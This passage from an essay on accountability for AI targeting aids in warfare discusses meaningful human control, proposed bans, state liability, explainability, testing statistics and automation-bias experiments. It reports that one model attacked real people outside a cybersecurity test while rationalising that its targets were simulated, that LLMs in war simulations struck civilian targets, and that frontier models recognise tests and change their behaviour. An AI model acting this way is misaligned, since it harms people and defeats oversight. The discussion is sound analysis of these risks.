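The division is useful because only the first gap resembles the one that Matthias described. An army could close the third by publishing figures, without settling any philosophical question about control. The division also explains why remedies disappoint people who wanted a different one, as when survivors receive a pension but no explanation of why the bomb fell.

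Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope to address all four through meaningful human control, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Governments and campaigners often use the phrase but have never agreed on a definition. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) proposes the legal doctrine of that name as a model for one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's version has two conditions. First, the whole system of people and machines must respond to the reasons that matter morally, such as whether families live in a building. Second, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both its capabilities and their own responsibility for it.

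An opaque aid has trouble meeting the first condition. If its recommendations depend on rooftop antennas but not on signs of family life, they do not reflect the commander's reasons, and its users may not notice until it nominates a home as a target. The second condition is easier to meet, since a test officer could understand the aid's record well enough even if they could not explain each score.

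*Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma for people who oversee AI in dangerous work. Software that blocks unsafe options may prevent harm, but by limiting the overseer's freedom it may also take away the genuine moral responsibility that was the reason for having a human overseer. A screen that let the commander choose only among strikes the software classified as safe might save the residents but weaken the commander's claim to have decided anything.

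### Whether the gap is new, or always bad

Filler thinks much of the worry is misplaced. Artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles had already distanced the people who use force from the people it kills, and he sees AI as another step in that direction. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, goes further, calling Sparrow's argument flawed and denying that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

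History partly supports Filler. Bomber crews in 1944 did not know whom they were killing, and nobody stood trial for most of those deaths. But the age of an injustice does not excuse it. Sparrow counts anti-personnel mines among the weapons that fail his test, because nobody decides who will step on them, so he could reply that Filler's cases are further examples of the problem.

The philosopher John Danaher offers a bolder reply, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In tragic choices, every option wrongs somebody, and the people who must choose suffer for it. Danaher argues that letting a machine carry part of the decision can spare them some of that burden. This argument has some appeal for a hospital short of ventilators, but less in targeting, where the commander's discomfort may be one of the few things protecting the residents.

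Suppose that human staff working without an aid would wrongly destroy ten homes in a campaign, and that investigators could find a culpable person each time. With the aid, the staff would destroy five, and nobody would be to blame for any of them. On Sparrow's moral premise that somebody must always answer, the first campaign is more just although twice as many families die in it, a conclusion few of those families would accept. Sparrow also argues, on practical grounds, that without identifiable wrongdoers prosecutions would collapse and wars would become more brutal, in which case the staff would destroy more than five homes even with the aid. That argument depends on evidence about deterrence. The argument from respect has to justify the extra deaths, and it is hard to see how it could.

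### What the proposed bans would cover

People who accept the gap, or who distrust opaque weapons for other reasons, often want a prohibition. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The group's definition covered weapons that select and attack targets without human input, as well as those under human supervision so limited that the human might as well be absent. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, a reply to critics of the weapons, describes the group's position as "forceful and unambiguous" and rejects the ban.

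Its later position, which it shares with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, is that a treaty should prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, prohibit those that target people, and require meaningful human control over the rest.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose design or use means that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It also asked them to prohibit autonomous weapons that apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target, on the time, area and scale of use, and on use near civilians. It also wants human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off.

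None of these proposals clearly covers the decision aid that scored the building. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, so its user does not choose the specific target, but here the commander did. The ICRC treats decision aids separately and asks that they support human judgment without replacing it. The Human Rights Watch definition from 2012 comes closest to covering the aid, since a campaigner could argue that an officer who approves a nomination in ten seconds is effectively absent. But Human Rights Watch was writing about supervised weapons, not lists that people approve, and it relied on the existing law of war when it criticised Israel's targeting software in 2024.

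Governments could extend either ICRC prohibition to decision aids. Extending the second would bar software from nominating people for attack. That would rule out Lavender, which scores individuals, but still allow Gospel, which locates buildings, and the aid in the example. Extending the first would bar nominations from any system whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and explain. A well-tested aid would pass if a measured error rate is enough to meet that standard. But if each score needs a reason, hardly any neural network could nominate a target, and the case for the ban would depend on how valuable such reasons are.

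A ban on decision aids would be harder to police than a ban on weapons. Inspectors can examine a drone, but after a strike they would struggle to tell whether a staff drew up its target list without an aid. The same program may both translate intercepted calls and rank buildings as targets. Sparrow predicted that once one country fielded weapons that needed no oversight, every other country would have a strong incentive to follow. That pressure is real in air combat, where seconds count, but weaker for a planned strike on a building. A ban limited to planned strikes would therefore put an army at less of a disadvantage, and might be more likely to last through a war.

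### Making the state answer

The other practical conclusion is to make the state pay compensation instead of looking for a guilty person. International law already does this in part. A state must make full reparation for a breach of its international obligations, and the acts of its armed forces count as its own. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its forces and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The state can be liable even if no court has convicted a colonel and nobody can explain the AI's 0.9.

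State responsibility still requires a breach. The duty to verify a target is a duty to do everything feasible, so a careful headquarters that made an honest mistake may not have violated it. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake excuses the state, but if it does, no one is liable in the case in the last row of the first table. Victims also have trouble bringing a claim. Claims between states belong to governments, which may drop them for diplomatic reasons. Foreign courts usually have to respect a state's immunity, as the International Court of Justice held in 2012 when Germany objected to Italian lawsuits over Nazi crimes. In the United States, the obvious suit is unavailable because the law bars claims over US combat operations.

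Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) raises the concern that autonomous weapons threaten victims' right to a remedy, because developers, operators and the machine all contribute to a decision and none is definitively responsible. But a remedy need not depend on finding an individual culprit, and Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, wants to separate the two. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, and domestic law has long allowed tort claims alongside criminal trials. Crootof's 2016 article *War Torts* proposed that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted wilfully. Her 2022 article of the same name extended the idea to any weapon, and to *lawful* attacks that harm civilians.

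The later version would cover the apartment house whether or not anyone was careless. The survivors would have to prove that the strike hurt them and whose aircraft it was, but would not need access to secret software. They would get money for medical care, burial and somewhere to live. Because a state can pay without admitting anything, they might not get an account of who decided and why, which Sparrow thought relatives deserve. Reparation in international law can include an acknowledgement or an apology, and a compensation scheme could require a published explanation, though armies would resist that requirement more than the payment.

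Whether liability would make strikes more careful depends on the size of the bill and on who pays it. Suppose that the state owes $100,000 for each death, or $4 million for a building with 40 residents. With the invented rates used earlier, an analyst who catches nine errors in ten lets one such strike through in every 2,000 nominations, and an analyst who catches none lets through one in 200. The expected bill per nomination is then:

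$4,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = $2,000 with a working check

$4,000,000 ÷ 200 = $20,000 without one

A good check would save $18,000 per nomination, enough to pay for a great deal of an analyst's time. A ministry facing that bill would want to know whether its analysts catch errors, and the present rules give it no equally direct reason to find out. Actual payments are far smaller. When Congress authorised discretionary payments for civilian harm in 2019, it capped them at $3 million a year worldwide, which is less than the hypothetical bill for one building.

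The incentive disappears if somebody else pays. American policing is a rough comparison. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found that governments paid about 99.98 percent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against officers between 2006 and 2011 in the places she studied. The money often does not come from the police budget. If the treasury paid for wrongful strikes, a targeting staff might never hear of the cost. Liability would also give the armed forces a new reason not to inspect strike sites, unless somebody independent counted the dead.

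Critics fear that state payments would let individuals escape accountability. Payments would change little for honest mistakes, which criminal law hardly covers now. The greater danger is with careless mistakes, because a ministry might settle with the family, seal the file and leave an officer who ignored three warnings in command. Crootof replies that war torts would add to war crimes law without replacing it, but officials might still treat payment as a substitute for prosecution. A scheme could guard against this by paying families promptly, regardless of fault, and sending every file to a separate disciplinary inquiry. Payment might even make that inquiry easier, since the ministry would no longer need to deny carelessness to protect its budget.

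## Whether a tested record can stand in for an explanation

Certificates, ministerial approvals and compensation schemes all work better when somebody knows how often an AI aid is wrong, but the rival camps disagree about whether knowing this is enough. One camp holds that a person who knows the measured error rate can knowingly accept the risk. On this view, opacity matters much less, and whoever holds the test data is the natural choice to accept the risk. The other camp holds that accepting the risk requires a reason to believe that a particular building is a command post, which test results alone cannot provide.

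### Reliability without reasons

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues in detail for putting less weight on explanations. He starts with weapons that have been in service for decades, such as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the radio signals of radar stations. He argues that soldiers who know when such a missile will work and when it won't can use it responsibly, even if they can't explain why it picked one signal over another.

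Machine learning makes that kind of knowledge harder to get, but Wood thinks people overstate the difficulty. He discusses a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. Nobody can predict exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but the same is true of a soldier. Its users need to know how the drone responds to a given obstacle, and testers can find out by building the obstacle.

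Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make software show which factors produced its outputs. Wood thinks the results mainly help engineers. An engineer who learns that the aid based a building's score on its rooftop antennas can change the training data. An analyst with ten minutes benefits much less, because a short explanation leaves out most of the subtle factors behind the score, and a full one takes too long to read and may require a computer science degree. Wood also worries that explainability could become a "check box". Officials might clear a system because it provides explanations, and commanders might then assume that anyone who can read them can operate it.

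He wants familiarity instead. He can tell apart six ways his dog Buddy sniffs, including the one that means Buddy knows there is food nearby. He could write down that this sniff is faster and more frantic, but a stranger wouldn't know what it was faster than. An animal psychologist may know far more about why dogs behave as they do and still be worse than Buddy's owner at predicting what Buddy will do.

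*AI, Trust, and Teaming* turns this into advice for armies that treat the users of opaque systems as handlers. Handlers should work with a system while engineers are still training it, try to trick or break it, and help repair it after it fails. They should also have the job of halting a strike when they think the system can't handle the situation. An analyst who had done all this might know that the aid overrates half-built houses but be unable to say why.

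Wood lists several ways AI differs from a dog. A fault in networked software can spread to many platforms at once. An AI system's mistake may also point to a deeper fault, such as training data that an enemy has poisoned, whereas a dog's mistake is usually isolated.

A dog handler sees within seconds that the dog has bitten the wrong man, but an analyst who forwards a targeting aid's nomination may never learn whether the building was a command post, especially if nobody inspects the rubble. Years of such work could make the analyst confident without making them better at spotting errors. So familiarity can't replace a record of the aid's mistakes, because the analyst needs that record to become familiar with the aid.

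### Advice that looks wrong and may be right

The case for records gets stronger if AI systems come to give better advice than commanders can judge. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this problem "unpredictable brilliance". His example is a 2016 match at the board game Go between Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game shocked the commentators. Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, said afterwards that humans never play it "because it's bad". AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing it at one in 10,000. Later commentators thought the move had won the game, and AlphaGo won the match by four games to one.

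Simpson imagines a headquarters in which an aid recommends sending a tank into streets where foot soldiers would normally go. Tanks are vulnerable to infantry in towns, so the plan looks reckless. The aid may have calculated that enemy infantry are almost certainly absent and that a tank's speed and firepower will win a crucial bridge. But the commander can't see those calculations, and the plan breaks the principles she would usually judge it by. She can only go on how reliable the aid is in general.

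Measuring that reliability is mainly the job of the people who tested the aid and approved it for operations. Simpson concludes that responsibility moves to them, and that a commander who uses the aid as they directed deserves neither blame if the plan fails nor praise if it works. He also argues that when an army knows the aid's advice achieves its objectives at less risk to soldiers and civilians, commanders have a duty to follow that advice.

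Simpson tests this against medicine, where a patient may prefer a diagnosis that a doctor can explain over a more accurate one that nobody can. He replies that patients are entitled to make that choice because the health at stake is their own, while a commander who insisted on explanations would be risking other people's lives. This is a good reply, because the residents of the apartment house would presumably choose an aid that kills fewer civilians over one that gives better explanations.

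But his argument has two weak points. First, overall reliability may be the wrong figure. Suppose an aid makes 90 conventional recommendations, of which 95 percent are sound, and 10 surprising ones, of which half are sound. Its overall record is about 90 percent, but a commander looking at a surprising plan has only even odds that it is sound. Testers could report the two figures separately, but ten cases are too few to give a good estimate for surprising plans.

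The other weak point is the condition that the army must *know* the aid is better. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself, each with fixed rules and a clear result, but no army can fight a war that many times. Simpson himself stresses that training never pits a force against its actual enemy, who keeps adapting once the fighting starts. His point implies that commanders will seldom be sure enough of an aid's superiority for the duty to apply.

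Records also work better for target nominations than for plans. Somebody can eventually establish whether a building was a command post, but if the commander rejects the tank plan, nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

### The official demand for reasons

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy and the ICRC's proposed ban both call for weapons that people can explain, but neither specifies how much a commander must understand. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes that states have promised that commanders will understand their AI systems, but without clear guidelines on how well.

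The legal argument behind the demand is stronger than the demand's wording. The ICRC holds that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out attacks must determine whether those attacks are lawful and answer for their determinations. It accepts that decision aids may reduce civilian harm if armies design and use them well. But an error rate for a whole class of buildings does not by itself show that attacking a particular one is lawful.

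A record can also measure the wrong thing. Wood and Rebera point out that a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy fighter and still miss facts that raise doubts about whether anyone should attack him. An aid that never mistook a home for a command post could still nominate a command post whose staff had begun to surrender. A test that checked only whether each target was a command post would count that nomination as a success.

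These arguments show that the commander needs facts about the building, but a drone that watched the door overnight could supply them without any explanation of the 0.9.

### Whether explanations help anyone catch an error

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's output, but many explanations don't. One common method produces a heatmap, which is meant to highlight the parts of an image that affected the model's output. Wood cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute, yet the two look very similar. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the learned weights of image models and found that some popular methods still produced much the same heatmaps, so those heatmaps can't have shown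 what the models had learned.

Language models can state their reasons fluently, but fluency may not make those reasons more reliable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an Anthropic model that had tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity test. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were only part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

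Explanations can still expose a bad model to someone who knows what to look for. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning trusted the model after seeing some of its predictions. Only three trusted it after seeing which parts of the pictures it had relied on.

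The results are worse for ordinary users who have to catch individual mistakes. In a 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. People who could see how a simple model worked out its prices were better at predicting its answers but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. The same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right.

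None of these experiments involved military analysts or lives at stake. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* says explanations might help a handler who already knows the system well, or might give that handler a false sense of security. It says only research on real teams can settle the question. So far, the evidence supports Wood's view that explanations help the people who build and repair models, but it gives a commander little reason to feel safer when the 0.9 comes with an explanation.

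### How 98 percent accuracy becomes 32 percent

Test results can mislead a commander too. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are command posts. An aid flags 95 percent of the command posts and only 2 percent of the other buildings:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command posts | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other buildings | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All buildings | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

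The share of flags that are right is:

95 ÷ 293 ≈ 32 percent

The aid classified 9,797 of the 10,000 buildings correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy. Yet about two-thirds of the buildings it flagged as command posts were something else. The city has 99 other buildings for every command post, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces more false flags than correct ones.

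The mix of buildings in the test can hide this. If testers try the same aid on 1,000 command posts and 1,000 other buildings, it will correctly flag 950 command posts and wrongly flag 20 other buildings. That makes 98 percent of its flags right, but the figure holds only for a city where half the buildings are command posts.

A second, independent piece of evidence could help a great deal. Suppose the headquarters has intercepted calls that the aid did not use, and these would confirm 80 percent of the real command posts but only 5 percent of the other buildings. They would confirm 76 of the 95 correct flags and about ten of the 198 false ones, so about 88 percent of the buildings that passed both checks would be command posts. If the aid had already used the calls, the second check would add little, and the share would stay near 32 percent.

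### Three hundred tests without an error

Now suppose that testers have a much better aid. They check 300 of its nominations against the truth, and all 300 are right. This doesn't show that the aid is never wrong. If its true error rate is *p*, and the nominations are independent, the chance of 300 correct ones in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power of 300. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the error rate at which so clean a record would be only 5 percent likely:

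(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01

So the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the aid is wrong no more than about 1 percent of the time. Its true error rate may be far lower, but these tests can't show that. Over a long campaign, a 1 percent error rate would add up to many mistaken strikes. As a rule of thumb, when no test produces an error, this upper limit on the error rate is three divided by the number of tests. Showing that the aid errs no more than once in 1,000 nominations would therefore take about 3,000 tests without an error.

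The tests also have to be independent of one another. Three hundred photographs of 20 command posts, set up by one battalion in the same style, are closer to 20 tests than to 300, and 20 tests without an error only limit the error rate to about 14 percent. An enemy may not even have 300 command posts that testers can confirm. Testers could add headquarters that their own army sets up on exercises, but then they would be measuring how well the aid finds friendly command posts. If they reuse the same 300 images for every new version, developers may end up tuning the model to those images.

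### When the record stops applying

The 1 percent limit holds only for conditions like those in the test. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that AI systems need far more scenario-based testing than older equipment did to judge whether they are ready. It says testers should check how a system handles changed conditions and inputs designed to confuse it, and whether its training data represent real operations. These checks are sensible, but they can cover only the changes that testers think of.

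Opacity makes this problem worse, which is the best argument for demanding explanations. If engineers knew what the aid responds to, they could say which new cities resemble the old one in the ways that matter. Without that knowledge, they have to test in each new setting or guess. Understanding the model would therefore make a tested record applicable to more settings, though engineers and certifying officials need that understanding more than the analyst does.

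An enemy trying to deceive the aid is harder to handle than a change in the weather. An error rate measured on ordinary buildings is reliable only if later buildings are much like the ones tested. If the enemy discovers that rooftop antennas raise the score, he can take down his own and put up dummies on apartment houses. The aid may then be wrong about nearly every building it nominates in that district, even though its software hasn't changed. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, but the results will depend on how inventive those people are. The enemy may also learn more about what the aid looks for from each real strike.

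A retrained model also needs a new record. If developers retrain the aid every month and confirming 300 nominations takes three months, no version will have a proper record until after it has been replaced. An army that wants to rely on records may have to accept fewer updates, even when developers believe a newer version is better.

Stale data can cause a wrong strike even when the model and the conditions are unchanged. Suppose the building was a command post when a drone filmed it, but the staff moved out a week later. Testers who compare each image with what the building was on the day of filming would count the nomination as correct. A faithful heatmap wouldn't help either, because the antennas in the old video were real. The analyst would need the date of each input, which the software could display even if nobody understood the neural network.

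Test data can confer only limited authority, because conditions in the field may differ from those tested. A test office can know better than anyone how the aid performed in the conditions it tried, yet may not know that residents have put up new aerials or that the enemy changed its habits last week. The headquarters is more likely to know about such changes, but to judge whether the record still applies, it needs the test office to tell it which conditions the record covers.

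### Testing models that propose strikes

Plans can't be scored against a set of correct answers, so testers of language models need another kind of record. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, the study of 90 simulated crises with three now-outdated models, shows one way to build one. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the 30 were strikes: five on military targets, five on sites with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model went through 30 simulations, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

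The study counted strikes on purely civilian targets as apparent breaches of the rule that attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones:

| Model | Simulations with at least one such strike | Average number per simulation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |

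The intervals are wide because 30 simulations is a small sample. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 showed a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes. Gemini-2.5's one-sixth is five simulations out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 35 percent. The region made no clear difference to strikes on civilian targets.

The study also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of casualties, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, averaged from three past attacks on similar places. Across all three models, the average expected casualties for the strikes they chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after four turns would have made every model look safer than it was over the whole crisis. This is another record that holds only for the conditions of the test, in this case how long the model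 had been running.

These numbers are a poor forecast of what would happen in a headquarters, and the study does not present them as one. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to attack, and the casualty figures are rough. The study also had no human baseline, so its results can't show whether officers playing the same crises would have spared more hospitals. Simpson says that autonomous weapons should put civilians at less risk than a force without them would, and applying that standard to a planning aid would require such a comparison. An army could repeat the test with its own model and instructions and a group of staff officers.

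Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Recent frontier models also often recognise tests, and Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, examined in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), suggests that this affects how they behave. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic has published little about how the model's behaviour changes as a result.

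A language model that avoids hospitals because it has detected that it is being tested could behave differently in a war. An image model that scores buildings is unlikely to have this problem. One partial remedy is to run the language model on a working headquarters' live data for some weeks without acting on its proposals, while officers record which of the proposed strikes they would have refused. The model would have fewer signs that it was being tested, and the test office would need the headquarters' help to compile the record.

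## Whether the person who approves still exercises judgment

An officer's refusals are worth recording only if the officer can tell a bad proposal from a good one. The case for letting commanders accept the risk depends on the same ability. If commanders and their analysts reject most of the targets the AI nominates wrongly, their approval is a safeguard, and it makes sense to hold them responsible for it. If they approve nearly everything, whoever set the AI's threshold for nominating targets has in effect chosen them, and the commander is a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the errors of a system they had little control over.

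Most of the evidence comes from games, simulators and surveys, with students, cadets and online volunteers standing in for officers.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Australia, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

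Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was about 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

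These figures show who follows an AI's advice. Because the advice was often right, they don't show who follows it when it is wrong, which is what a headquarters needs to know.

### West Point cadets do better

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the five easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the comparison group switched to its answer about 18 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and the cadets about 8 percent (4.4 to 12.1), after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

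The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Analysts who behaved like these cadets would make good use of a published error rate.

Even so, many of the AI's mistakes would probably have got past them. The cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice. If they were as accurate before the advice arrived in the easier rounds, this is what happened when the AI was wrong:

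23% already wrong + 8% talked out of a right answer = 31% wrong in the end

This estimate is rough because the real rounds were harder than practice, but it suggests that cadets would fail to correct about three in ten of the AI's errors, whereas the earlier calculation of wrongful strikes assumed one in ten. Most of those errors would go uncorrected because the cadet had independently made the same mistake, which no warning about automation bias would prevent.

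Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets did better than the public because of their military and AI training, but cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, while the public took it in 2022. Once the researchers accounted for the difference between the two groups, people's background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which weakens the idea that AI training explains the result.

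The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the participant had nothing to change. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people playing five easier rounds each would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9), close to the 1,592 used in the analysis.

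### When the label makes no difference

An Australian experiment found no automation bias. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed officer cadets film clips of a person approaching a soldier. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried a correct or incorrect text label, like the ones image-recognition software produces. Fifty-four cadets saw clear clips and 27 others saw blurred ones. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either group.

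Wrong labels did not mislead the cadets, perhaps because they could usually rely on their own eyes, but correct labels did not help them either. For one set of clear clips, assuming a wrong label, the researchers' model gave a 94 percent chance of a correct decision when a person in military dress held a rifle, but 32 percent when the same person held a camera. A correct label would have made little difference. The researchers attribute the mistakes to the camera's unusual shape.

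The group of 27 was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 70 percent with no label, 87 percent with a wrong label and 90 percent with a right one. A wrong label is unlikely to improve decisions that much, so much of the difference is probably noise. The result is somewhat reassuring about decisions that depend on seeing whether a person is holding a rifle, but less so about decisions on a building whose use can't be seen from above.

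### Four seconds to decide

Time pressure might make people defer more to AI. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators. Participants had either 15 or four seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. In morally difficult cases, where an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, they attacked about 60 percent of the time. The researchers reported that neither AI advice nor time pressure affected how often participants attacked.

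Participants felt less responsible with AI advice, rating their responsibility at 69.1 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75.2 when deciding alone. The shorter time limit lowered the average from 73.3 to 70.8. Both drops are small, and participants still felt largely responsible. The paper gives no figures for how often they followed wrong advice, so it cannot show whether time pressure made them defer to the AI.

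Salatino and colleagues describe two experiments that bear more directly on this question. In one, participants had 4.5 or nine seconds to screen each luggage X-ray. They accepted many of the software's incorrect recommendations, but time pressure also hurt their performance when they worked without the software. In the other, participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject the software's advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send, and they caught fewer of its errors when they had only 12. These limits are close to the approval times that journalists have reported from Gaza.

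An adviser can also change how much harm people think is acceptable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The total would be six million deaths if they sacrificed all the soldiers and four million if they sacrificed all the civilians.

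When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. The share was almost the same with a robot adviser (49 percent) as with a human one (48 percent), although several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed again. No comparison group answered repeatedly without advice, so some might have changed anyway. But everyone who changed after the second recommendation moved towards protecting civilians, as advised. A commander might likewise accept a larger blast radius because the aid presented the plan as the one that saved the most soldiers.

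### What officers trust, and what pilots do

Senior officers seem fairly demanding when asked how much they trust military AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated their trust in several fictional military uses of AI, which varied at random in nine ways, such as precision, autonomy and casualties. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian casualties lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09, and international regulation raised it by about the same amount.

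Unlike a commander, these officers knew how many civilians would die before they gave their ratings. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. But an aid with 98 percent accuracy can still be wrong about most of the buildings it flags, as in the earlier example of a city with few command posts.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve technologies they don't trust. A survey of officers' attitudes therefore cannot show how many AI recommendations they would reject when working in a headquarters.

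Experience does not make people immune to automation bias. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false engine-fire warning that their other instruments did not support. Nearly all shut down the engine, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. Crews in combat have also gone along with faulty systems, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

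In a later study by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as online volunteers, so the volunteers are poor stand-ins for the military in at least this respect. Horowitz and Kahn had originally seen no reason to expect the public to differ from the people who would identify aircraft in a real operation. Cadets may also be poor stand-ins for a colonel, who has more experience and authority but also a superior asking for targets. The cadets took part for a tiny amount of course credit, and their mistakes harmed no one.

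### Giving orders and passing them on

A nomination passes through several people, and each may feel that someone else made the decision. The psychologist Emilie Caspar has studied how orders affect the "sense of agency", the feeling of having caused an action and its effects. In her experiments, a volunteer can typically earn a little money by giving another volunteer a mild electric shock. Researchers measure agency partly by asking people to estimate the delay between pressing a key and its effect, which people tend to judge as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. In a 2016 experiment, Caspar and colleagues found that the delay seemed longer to people acting under orders than to people choosing freely.

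The person who gives an order might gain the sense of agency that the person obeying loses. *Only giving orders?*, another of Caspar's studies, calls this the "socially optimistic" hypothesis. Under the pessimistic alternative, neither feels like the author of the act, because the person giving the order did not carry it out and the person obeying did not choose it. An earlier experiment by Roland Pfister and colleagues fits the pessimistic view, since neither leaders nor followers judged the delay before the final outcome as shorter.

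*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* examines the situation closest to that of a military headquarters. Caspar's team used brain scans and electrical recordings to compare people who gave orders to deliver a shock with people who only passed those orders on. The sense of agency did not differ between the two roles. Both roles altered empathy for the victim's pain, compared with delivering the shock directly.

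In the example, the analyst, the commander and the aircrew could each have felt like an intermediary and left the checking to someone else. That is an inference from experiments with electric shocks, and none of these studies shows that a weaker sense of agency makes people check less carefully.

### Whom people blame

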